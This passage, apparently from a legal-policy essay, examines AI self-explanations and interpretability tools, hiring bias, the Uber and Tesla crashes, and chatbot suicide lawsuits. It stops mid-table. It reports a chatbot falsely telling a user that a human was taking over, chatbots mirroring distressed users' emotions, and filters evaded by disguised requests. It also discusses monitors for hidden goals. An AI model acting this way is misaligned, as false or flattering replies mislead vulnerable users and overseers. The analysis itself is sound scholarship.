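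However, the scoring formula compares lists of numbers and does not test whether the English is true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) gives the example of a description with two claims, that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to rebuild the activation. If so, replacing the second with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class might hardly change the score.

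Šekrst and Geld prefer tests that intervene in the model. In one test, Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found that the concept of Texas became active before it answered "Austin". When they replaced the concept of Texas with that of California inside the model, the answer changed to "Sacramento". If Texas had played no part in the original answer, the swap should have made no difference.

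Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their main findings by other methods, and acknowledge that their training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions. Šekrst and Geld reply that confirmation is hardest to get where it matters most, for example when nobody knows whether a model has a hidden goal. They fear that a regulator who has read that the tool reveals a model's thoughts will treat its output as testimony, or will take output that shows no sign of wrongdoing as proof of innocence.

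Two other studies tested whether such tools can identify what made a difference to a model's behaviour. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave a small model 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marked the right answer to the first 30 and a wrong answer to the last. If the model got the last one wrong, they removed the square and asked again to see whether it had caused the mistake. They then checked whether someone could tell this from the tool's description. They also reduced the tool's false claims about the text, but this did not make it better at detecting the square's influence, possibly because activations contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

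*Would this change your answer?* (2026) offers similar evidence. It tested whether these tools help predict if an edit to a prompt will change a model's behaviour, and found that they added nothing to what could be predicted from reading the transcript. When an edit did change the behaviour, the tools' descriptions explicitly stated the cause only 0.6% of the time. A description might therefore show that a hiring system had registered an applicant's race but not whether her race had counted against her, which is what she would have to prove.

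Anthropic still wants to use methods that inspect a model's internal activity to catch misbehaviour as it happens. In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that improving, evaluating and deploying these methods was becoming more urgent, because models may do more of their thinking without writing it down. A monitor can be useful even if it is often wrong, because a false alarm only takes someone time to investigate. But a court that relied on a false account of a system's reasons could decide a case wrongly.

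### Why a manager might need the system's reasons

People act on AI systems' advice, which is partly why it matters whether they can find out the systems' reasons. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) imagine a human resources manager, Herbert, whose hiring software recommends rejecting April, a Black woman. The software is biased against Black women, but a trustworthy body has accredited it, and Herbert, who has no reason to suspect the bias, follows the recommendation.

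Herbert knows that he is rejecting April but is in no position to know that he is discriminating against her. Baum and colleagues compare him to a woman who turns on a light and, through a freak fault, electrocutes her neighbour. She is responsible for turning on the light but not for the electrocution, and Herbert is likewise responsible for the rejection but not for the discrimination. If the developers could not have foreseen the bias either, nobody is responsible for the discrimination, which is the kind of responsibility gap that Matthias described.

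Their solution is to leave the final decision to a person and give that person the system's reasons. If Herbert learned that April's college, hobbies and postcode had counted heavily against her, he might notice that the college was a historically Black one and look more closely.

In a second version of the story, Herbert has already put April among his top three candidates, for good but not conclusive reasons, and the software leaves her out. The software may be biased, or its data may show that people with her combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Without an explanation Herbert can't tell which, so his choice to follow or ignore the advice would be arbitrary. Baum and colleagues conclude that unexplained advice is pointless when he agrees with it and unusable when he doesn't. They concede that he could sometimes rely on the software's track record, as people do with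 many instruments they don't understand, but a track record for hiring is hard to establish because nobody sees how the rejected candidates would have done.

They also argue that a counterfactual explanation would be less useful to Herbert than a list of reasons. Suppose April got into Yale after her mother bribed someone, and Herbert learns that the software would have recommended her if there had been no bribe. The software may have ignored her degree because of the bribe, or it may have treated the bribe as evidence of bad character. Herbert might agree with the first reason but not the second, and the counterfactual doesn't tell him which one the software used.

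This argument works well for the second version of the story, in which Herbert has to weigh the software's considerations against his own. He needs less in the first version. He could learn from a counterfactual that April would have ranked higher had she been white, and he would then know that following the advice meant discriminating against her.

In both versions the explanation has to be faithful. If a language model gave Herbert a respectable but false reason for rejecting April, he would again discriminate without being able to know it, and he would have a better excuse than before because he had asked. Baum and colleagues accept that a system's real reasons may be inaccessible, too complicated for people to grasp, or nonexistent. They suggest approximating the system with a simpler one, as LIME does, and taking the reasons from the simpler one. But two systems can make the same recommendations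 for different reasons, so Herbert might be weighing the simpler system's reasons rather than those of the system that advised him.

### Whether a machine has reasons to give

A more basic objection is that a machine can supply only a causal history. People take their reasons to count in favour of what they do, but Baum and colleagues do not require this awareness of machines. For them, a system's reasons are the pieces of information that play a certain role in determining its output. A critic could object that a thermostat would then turn on the heating for the reason that the room is cold. It would also be hard to say why Quinn's man who turns on radios lacks a reason to do so, since something inside him reliably makes him do it.

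Šekrst and Geld raise a similar doubt about an experiment with Anthropic's tool. Researchers changed a description to say that even numbers were penalized rather than rewarded and adjusted the model's activations to match, and the model's choices changed. This shows that the internal state affected the choices, but that state could have been a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions, or just a tendency to produce certain numbers.

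This objection matters little when Herbert makes the decision. He can judge for himself whether April's qualifications suggest that she will soon leave, without settling whether the software "took" them to suggest it. If he rejects her, the reasons are his own, and April can ask him for them. The objection is much more serious if the software rejects her without involving Herbert. Then perhaps nobody took anything as a reason to reject her, and a court can learn only what caused the rejection, unless it is willing to infer a purpose from the system's behaviour.

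### Why courts listen to people

People also give false explanations of their own behaviour. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. When asked to explain themselves, they may rely on general beliefs about why people do such things. Claude's account of carrying the 1 closely resembles these explanations.

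In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, and sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking them to explain their choice. Many participants did not notice, and gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. If courts accept testimony from people who can make this mistake, it may seem unfair to dismiss what a language model writes about itself.

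The psychological evidence is more mixed than these examples suggest. Smith and Miller pointed out in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson had compared what individuals reported with effects measured across groups, which can't establish what any one person had access to. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon distinguished between reporting what you were attending to, which people can often do reliably, and explaining why you did something, which takes further inference. The delivery driver is probably right that she was reading an address off her phone, even if she is wrong about why she didn't wait until she had parked.

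Courts can test an unreliable witness by cross-examination. A lawyer might question a driver, for example, to find gaps and contradictions in her story. A language model is easier to question in one respect, because a lawyer could ask it the same question a thousand times, or change one fact and ask again. But a consistent story is not necessarily true. A model that adds numbers by another method could still say every time that it carried the 1. And a model questioned in a new conversation about last month's decision may have nothing to go on except the records it receives, whereas the driver was present at the events she describes.

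Witnesses who lie can go to prison for perjury, though that threat does not prevent the honest mistakes that Nisbett and Wilson described. A language model has no comparable incentive to tell the truth, but its developer could train it to give more faithful explanations. Young cites work in which such training narrowed the gap between stated and actual reasoning. However, developers can reward accurate explanations only if they know the real reasons, as they do when they have planted a hint.

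The most important difference between a human witness and a language model is probably that judges and jurors have the same sort of mind as the witness. They know what it is like to be late and distracted, and how people shade the truth when embarrassed, so they have some basis for deciding whether a driver's story is plausible. Plausibility is much weaker evidence with a language model. The model learned to explain itself from text that people wrote, so its explanations tend to sound like a person's whether or not anything similar happened inside it.

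Courts look for independent evidence, such as phone records, even when they have human witnesses. Johansson and colleagues could tell that their participants were wrong only because they had kept a record of which face each person chose. Herbert could likewise treat the hiring software's explanation as a claim to check. If the explanation is that April lacks experience, he can look at her CV, and he can submit altered versions of her application, as Stewart proposed for job applicants. But a convincing false explanation would make him less likely to check.

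## Car crashes under shared control: who is blamed

Someone supervising a car that drives itself may have two seconds to check what the software is doing, whereas Herbert could spend an afternoon checking the hiring software's advice. In two fatal American crashes, software was steering while a person was supposed to watch the road, and neither the software nor the person stopped the car. Investigators could reconstruct much of what happened from the cars' data, but it was harder to decide who should be held responsible.

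### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to monitor the car and take over in an emergency, was in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

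| Seconds before impact | The software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object | |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown" several times | |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as unknown and plans to steer around her | |
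| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle directly in the car's path, and holds off braking for one second | |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer away |

The software used an object's type and past movements to predict its path. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of her movements. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would continue along their lane and that unknown objects would stay still, so it did not predict that she would walk in front of the car.

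Uber's engineers had made the software wait one second before braking hard in an emergency, because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If hard braking could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the software would not brake hard to soften the impact. Uber relied on Vasquez to step in, but the car gave her no warning until a fifth of a second before it hit Herzberg.

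Vasquez had spent about a third of the drive looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show throughout. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash, and it named her distraction as the probable cause. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023) reports that her lawyers later said she had instead been looking at work messages on another phone.

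The NTSB also found that Uber had removed or neglected other safeguards:

- Uber had disabled Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In a simulation by Volvo, that braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Uber solved the radar problem within nine months of the crash.
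- About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars.
- It had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely checked the recordings. When it did look, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in under a year. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed Vasquez's.

Research cited by the NTSB shows that people are very bad at monitoring automated systems for failures, and that they get worse as the system becomes more reliable. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, called the sequence of events "predictable except for the exact time and place". Uber knew that people cross roads away from crosswalks, since it trained its operators with motorised dummies to watch for them, though it could not have known that its car would hit this woman on this night.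 Critics of Matthias make much the same argument about the learning lift.

Uber faced no criminal charges. Sheila Polk, a county attorney who reviewed the case because the local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber, wrote in a letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. Polk (2019) gave no reasons, so it is unclear whether she thought Uber had taken enough care or only that a crime would be hard to prove. Fortune (2019) reported that the company had settled with Herzberg's family.

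Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer replied that Uber should share the blame, because a crash was only a matter of time once it had put her in the car alone.

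### The moral crumple zone

Vasquez's lawyer was describing what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a 2019 article, Elish argued that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly protect the technology and its makers by absorbing the blame for a failure that person had little control over. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. Much of the criticism fell on the pilots, who suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had little practice with because of automation.

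Vasquez fits this description only in part. She could have prevented the crash by doing what Uber paid her to do, and she broke a rule she knew about, which is good reason to blame her. But Uber gave her a task that people do badly, removed the colleague who might have kept her alert, and then relied mainly on her attention to guard against a fault in its software. A fair judgement would consider both her conduct and Uber's, but the criminal courts considered only hers. The NTSB cannot make up for this, because it does not assign fault and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages.

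Elish's idea also explains why it can be misleading to say that a human was "in the loop". A supervisor who has formal authority over a machine but cannot realistically exercise it can still be prosecuted, even though she does not provide what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call meaningful human control.

### Do people blame the human more?

If Elish is right, people who hear about a crash will blame the human more than the machine, even if both made the same mistake. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments that tested this with American participants. Each participant read about a car that killed a pedestrian. In the shared-control stories, one driver was in charge and the other was supposed to correct any errors. Each driver could be a person or a machine. Participants rated each driver's blame from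 0 to 100. In the first three experiments they also rated how much each had caused the death, and the researchers analysed the two ratings together.

In some stories the main driver was on a safe course and the backup driver swerved into the pedestrian. Participants blamed whichever driver had made the mistake, and it made little difference whether that driver was human. In other stories the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the backup driver did nothing, as in the Tempe crash. Both drivers had made a mistake, and participants blamed the human more than the machine in all five experiments.

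| Experiment | Participants who rated shared control | What they read | Extra points for the human when both erred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | A short description | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | A short description | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | A choice between killing one pedestrian and killing five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | A realistic news story | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000 | The same kind of news story | 2.6 |

The first experiment also included cars with two human or two machine drivers, which its figure of 786 covers.

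The second experiment most clearly supports the crumple zone. When a fully automated car failed to avoid the pedestrian, participants gave the machine or its maker an average of 75.6 points. When the machine made the same mistake with a human supervisor on board, this fell to 59.5. The supervisor's presence drew some of the blame away from the machine, even though she had done nothing to make its failure less serious. A company that wants to protect its reputation therefore has a reason to keep a person in the driver's seat even if that person makes the car no safer.

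Awad and colleagues predicted that juries would be biased towards clearing carmakers in such cases, and suggested that legislators, rather than courts, should set safety standards. Their data support a weaker conclusion. The fifth experiment is the best guide to public opinion, because its participants were representative of the American population. They rated the human's blame only 2.6 points higher than the machine's, which they put at about 66 out of 100, so they were not clearing the manufacturer. The scale also allowed participants to blame both drivers heavily, whereas a jury dividing fault has to make its percentages add up to 100.

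It is also unclear what people mean when they blame a car. Many participants may have used the car to stand for its maker, since those who rated the car gave similar answers to those who rated the company. Others may have meant only that the car caused the death, as one might blame a forest fire for destroying homes.

### A jury divides the fault

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Florida jury had to divide fault for a crash. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo on Autopilot, which steers the car and controls its speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

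Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out the evidence in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Much of it counted against the driver, McGee. He told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking. He had overridden Autopilot's 45 mph limit by pressing the accelerator, and he accepted that it was his job to notice stop signs. If he had looked up, he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away.

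There was also evidence against Tesla. The car had detected the stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian, but it did not sound a warning or brake. The owner's manual said that the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet the software let McGee use it on a country road with junctions. In the three months he had owned the car, it had recorded 23 "strikeouts" against him for inattentive driving. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and continuing to use Autopilot. Tesla had stated in a commercial that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons", though there was no evidence that McGee had seen it.

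In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee was not on trial because he had already settled, according to *Tesla Argues It Deserves a New Florida Trial*. The jurors valued the victims' losses at $129 million, including $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, which Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) breaks down as $19.5 million to the estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, so Tesla owed about $243 million in all.

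The verdict partly fits the experiments, since the jurors assigned the driver twice as much fault as Tesla. But they also awarded punitive damages, which shows that they thought Tesla's conduct deserved punishment. One probable reason is that they had heard about the manual, the strikeouts and the advertising, whereas the participants in the experiments learned nothing about how the manufacturer had designed or sold its car. If people blame the nearest human mainly because they know nothing about anyone else's decisions, then evidence about those decisions should reduce this tendency.

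However, a single verdict is weak evidence for this. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment Opinion*. *Benavides* was the first such trial with a victim outside the car. The Florida jury was also deciding a claim for compensation, which requires less proof than the criminal charges prosecutors considered in Tempe. Uber paid compensation to the family of Herzberg, the woman its car killed, and if they had gone to trial, a jury might well have held Uber partly at fault too.

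The jurors could reach their verdict without knowing exactly why the car didn't brake. The two sides disagreed about whether McGee had disabled the emergency braking by pressing the accelerator, and an expert for the victims never concluded that the braking should have activated. But the main claims were about the design of Autopilot and Tesla's warnings, under the rules on defective products. A jury could fault Tesla for letting an inattentive driver keep using Autopilot on an unsuitable road, whatever the software did in the last few seconds. Juries do not explain their percentages, so nobody can tell how much of Tesla's 33% was for allowing Autopilot on that road, for the strikeouts or for the advertising.

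Tesla has a serious argument about causation. The victims' experts accepted that McGee might have been distracted by his phone even without Autopilot, and that restricting Autopilot to suitable roads would not have stopped him from accelerating. But they thought confusion about what Autopilot could do had made him complacent. That is plausible but hard to prove about an individual driver in a particular crash.

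Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial (Electrek, 2026). In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In July business groups filed a brief arguing that the verdict would force carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). Based on Tesla's share of the compensation, that limit would be about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), one of the groups supporting Tesla, lists the appeal as pending.

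### A traffic offence with no driver

When no one is in the driver's seat, there is no nearby human to blame. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, saw a driverless taxi make an illegal U-turn. The taxi belonged to Waymo, a sister company of Google. The officers stopped it but could not write a ticket, because a ticket for a moving violation had to go to a driver. The department reported the error to Waymo.

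Officers who saw a driverless car make an illegal U-turn understood what it had done and which rule it had broken, but California law did not let them attribute the offence to anyone. Legislators had already passed a remedy in 2024 that did not take effect until July 2026. Police can now send the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", which the manufacturer must pass on to the Department of Motor Vehicles, the agency that issues the permits driverless cars need.

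A notice carries no fine, so its effect depends on how the department responds, which can include restricting or suspending the company's permit. This is probably better than a ticket, because a fine that would annoy a human driver hardly matters to a large company. A record of the same illegal turn in 50 places could also reveal a fault that the company can correct in all of its cars. But the notice only records which rule the car broke, so somebody still has to investigate the cause.

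### Britain names the responsible company in advance

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which resulted from a review by the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission, requires responsibility for a car's driving to be assigned before the car goes on the road. The government may authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", normally the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for ensuring that the car continues to meet that standard.

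A person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge". While the car drives itself, she cannot be prosecuted for how it drives, though she remains responsible for matters such as insurance. If she needs to take over, the car must alert her and give her enough time to respond. If nobody on board has this role, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. Under an earlier law, from 2018, the insurer of a self-driving car compensates crash victims first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

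Under the Act, a car commits a traffic infraction if it does something that would have been an offence had a person been driving. A regulator can therefore call the U-turn wrong without deciding whether the car intended anything. The responsible company must answer for the infraction, and regulators can fine it, order it to change its cars or withdraw its authorisation without proving that anyone had a guilty mind.

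The Act would have helped in San Bruno, but it would not have protected Vasquez or McGee. A car does not count as self-driving under the Act if a person has to watch the road and be ready to intervene immediately, so both would still have been the drivers. The Act also prohibits marketing that could confuse people about whether a car can drive itself, which addresses part of the case against Tesla. The moral crumple zone arises from shared control, and British law deals with it mainly by making companies choose between a car that needs a driver and one that doesn't. Some of the problem could return when a self-driving car signals its user to take over. She may have been reading or watching a film, as the law intended to allow, but she loses her immunity if she fails to respond in time.

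The Act can also identify a responsible company without settling whether anyone is to blame for a death. The legal standard is based on a careful and competent human driver, and a car may meet that standard overall but still kill someone in a way that no such driver would. The company would have to deal with the regulator, and the insurer would pay, but it might turn out that nobody had done anything wrong.

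Legislators recognised that victims and engineers also need to know what went wrong. The Act makes it a crime for a company to withhold or falsify important safety information, with heavier penalties if this leads to death or serious injury. It also provides for inspectors who investigate crashes without assigning blame, much as the NTSB does. The government announced in 2025 that it planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027, so nobody yet knows how well these investigations will work.

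Crashes involving newer self-driving systems may be harder to explain than the Uber crash in Tempe. Uber's software gave every object a label and a predicted path, so investigators could see that it changed a label from "vehicle" to "bicycle" and lost track of a woman crossing the road. Some newer systems use a single neural network to turn camera images directly into steering and braking, and need not produce any such labels. After a crash, the company could hand over every record it had and still be unable to explain why the car did not stop.

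## A chatbot and a suicide: treating behaviour as a product defect

The jury in *Benavides* could hold Tesla partly responsible under the law on defective products without settling why the car did not brake. Several families have asked American courts to apply the same law to chatbots, after relatives died by suicide following long conversations with the chatbots. A car that runs a stop sign has obviously gone wrong, but a chatbot that writes warm, agreeable messages to a distressed teenager may be working much as its developer intended. A court therefore has to decide whether the design itself was at fault.

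### A mother's claim against Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI shortly after he turned 14 in April 2023. The app uses a large language model to let people converse with invented characters. Setzer talked to one based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, and Fortune (2026) reports that some of the conversations were sexual. His mental health declined severely, and he died by suicide in 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, where the technology originated. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, her complaint alleges that the developer designed the app to manipulate users and that the app misrepresented itself as a real person and even a lover.

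The defendants asked the federal court in Florida to dismiss the case. At that stage an American judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether the law would then offer a remedy. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed.

Conway first had to decide whether the app was a product, because strict liability for defects applies only to products. Courts do not generally treat words or ideas as products, so a reader who follows bad advice in a book can't normally sue the publisher for selling a defective product. Conway ruled that the app was a product so far as Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia alleged, among other defects, that the app lacked age checks and a way to report problems. Conway reasoned that even if the conversations had harmed Setzer, they were possible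 only because of the alleged defects.

The defendants also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the claims. Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. But she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", because the defendants had not explained why words that a language model strings together should count as speech. Her wording left the question open, although Courthouse News reported that she had found the company's language models not to be speech.

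Google stayed in the case, partly because Garcia alleged that it had helped build the underlying model and was therefore like the manufacturer of a faulty component. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a critical commentary by law professor Goldman, warns that this reasoning could make anyone who supplies a model strictly liable for whatever other companies build with it. Developers might then stop supplying models to others.

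No higher court reviewed the ruling. A request for an early appeal failed in July 2025, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case, as JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports. The parties did not disclose the terms, and the court filings contain no admission of liability.

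Lawyers still disagree about what Conway decided. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), a statement from an organisation representing Garcia, describes the core issue as whether the language model itself is a defective product. A commentary on Mondaq by the law firm Arnold & Porter treats the product question as unresolved. Conway's order supports a reading between these two, since she accepted the app as a product only for some claims, and only to let them go forward.

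### The Raine family's case against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege, according to the law firm Tyson & Mendes, that the company's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content but that OpenAI did not intervene. They later alleged that OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards on conversations about self-harm in the months before he died, as Ostrovsky (2025) reported in Time. OpenAI denies responsibility. According to The Decoder, its lawyers say ChatGPT pointed Raine to sources of support more than 100 times, and that he got past its safety filters by disguising his intentions.

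The case has made little progress towards a trial. In February 2026 the Superior Court of California's *Order re Petition for Coordination* (2026) joined it with 11 other cases against OpenAI, over the Raines' objection, and paused all 12 until they had a trial judge. By October lawyers were still filing cases they expected to join the group. Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that eight state attorneys general had also sued the company. No court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT was defective or whether it contributed to Raine's death.

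### From a conversation to a design

A product has a design defect if it is unreasonably dangerous even when the manufacturer makes it exactly as planned. Californian courts use two tests. Under the first, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The Raines argue that ChatGPT fails this test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Under the second, the court weighs the design's risks against its benefits, considering whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost. Once the claimant has shown that the design caused the harm, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to warn of a danger, even if the design was acceptable, and neither kind of claim requires proof of what a chatbot meant.

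*Shamblin v. OpenAI*, one of the cases joined with the Raines', shows how this changes the questions a court asks. Zane Shamblin, who was 23, died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT. *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (McGuireWoods, 2025) discusses his parents' complaint, which describes a message stating that a human was taking over the conversation, when no human was. If a helpline volunteer had written that, people would call it a lie and want to know whether she realised it was false and why she wrote it.

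In a product claim, the message counts as a design failure, and the court examines OpenAI's conduct rather than the model's. It asks why the software could announce a handover it had no means of making, whether OpenAI could have blocked such messages or put users through to a real person, and whether the company warned users that nobody would step in. Engineers' testimony, internal records and test results can answer these questions, even if nobody can explain why the model produced that sentence that night.

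A product-defect verdict may be correct without describing what the family believes happened. The family believes that the chatbot encouraged the suicide, but the verdict is that the software lacked an adequate safeguard. In 2017 a Massachusetts judge convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter for pressing her boyfriend, in texts and phone calls, to end his life. The judge considered what she knew about the danger he was in and what she should have done about it. Carter's words were themselves the wrong, whereas in a product case the chatbot's words are evidence of a defect.

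The families' lawyers argue that OpenAI made its chatbot seem like somebody. Their memorandum to the court lists humanlike mannerisms, a memory that stored intimate details, and a tendency to mirror and affirm users' emotions. If they are right, a user who felt abandoned was responding to the product as its designers could have expected. A finding about missing safeguards hardly captures that, even if software can't betray anyone and nobody was there to deceive or abandon Shamblin.

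Some claims keep part of the moral complaint by directing it at the company. Conway let Garcia sue for deceptive trade practices, partly because Character.AI offered characters labelled "Psychologist" and "Therapist". The attorneys general mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. But the claim that came closest to accusing the defendants of cruelty was intentional infliction of emotional distress, and Conway dismissed it because she did not consider their conduct outrageous.

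### Free speech, misuse and safer designs

Goldman thinks a chatbot's words are plainly speech. He also thinks Conway's distinction between the app and its expressions is illusory, because nobody can discuss the app's defects without discussing what it does. He considers design choices part of a developer's own expression. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, argued in a brief that the ruling broke with a tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media. Meetali Jain, one of Garcia's lawyers, told MLex that a chatbot's words lack the expressive intent behind a book or a song. Her argument is weak, because readers have a right to receive speech whatever produced it, and a developer may have definite intentions about how its model writes.

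The speech objection is stronger against some of the alleged defects than others. A rule against announcing a handover that will not happen restricts only a false statement about the product, which the First Amendment barely protects. Age checks are more contentious. Goldman believed that the government could not require them online, but in June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring them on pornographic websites. The objection is strongest against the claim that a chatbot was too agreeable, because a court would have to decide which opinions and sympathies the chatbot should have expressed.

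OpenAI's main answer to the Raines is that their son misused ChatGPT. In its terms, the company prohibited users from asking for advice about self-harm and told them not to rely on the output as their only source of truth, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, told reporters he was amazed that OpenAI would accuse the boy of breaking its terms, PC Gamer reports. Product law largely supports Edelson, because manufacturers have to allow for misuse they can foresee, and OpenAI evidently foresaw that some users would ask for advice about self-harm, since it prohibited them from doing so.

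OpenAI's argument about causation is stronger. American courts have often treated suicide as a person's own act, which breaks the link between someone else's carelessness and the death. The company has also told the court that there are "difficult facts" about Raine's mental health and circumstances. The family can respond that a safeguard against self-harm exists to protect people who are already at risk. If so, his vulnerability makes the lack of a safeguard more serious, though the family would still have to persuade a jury that having one would have made a difference.

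It is also unclear what OpenAI should have built instead. An engineer can point to a bolt that should have been thicker, but nobody can trace a chatbot's output to a specific piece of programming, as the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) points out. The Raines, however, allege that OpenAI already had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI now also sends parents safety notifications about their teenagers' use of ChatGPT, so that safeguard was evidently feasible.

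A feasible design may not be a safer one, however. Software that ended a conversation whenever a user mentioned suicide might leave that person more isolated. The families' lawyers object both that ChatGPT pressed users to keep talking and that it left them unsupported in a crisis. To choose between designs, a court needs evidence of how people in distress respond to each, which the transcript of one conversation can't provide.

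### Europe's presumptions

Under the new Product Liability Directive, European courts will sometimes be able to decide such cases without finding out what went wrong inside the software. EU member states must apply the directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), from 9 December 2026. It covers products that come onto the market from that date, while the 1985 directive still governs older ones. The new directive explicitly counts software as a product, and DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that the preamble treats AI developers as manufacturers.

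Liability under the directive is strict. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider its foreseeable uses, the needs of its intended users and any ability to keep learning after release. Claimants can recover for death and medically recognised psychological harm. A company can't exclude liability through its terms of use, though a court may reduce the compensation if the injured person was partly at fault.

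Conway's distinction between an app and its expressions could also come up in Europe. The preamble excludes information from the definition of a product, and in 2021 the Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because it had printed harmful health advice. A developer might argue that a chatbot's reply is information too, and the claimant would answer that the defect lies in the software that generated it.

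The claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and can require the company to present it in a form that is easy to understand. The court must protect trade secrets, but they do not automatically justify withholding evidence. In several situations, the court must also presume part of what the claimant would otherwise have to prove.

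| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
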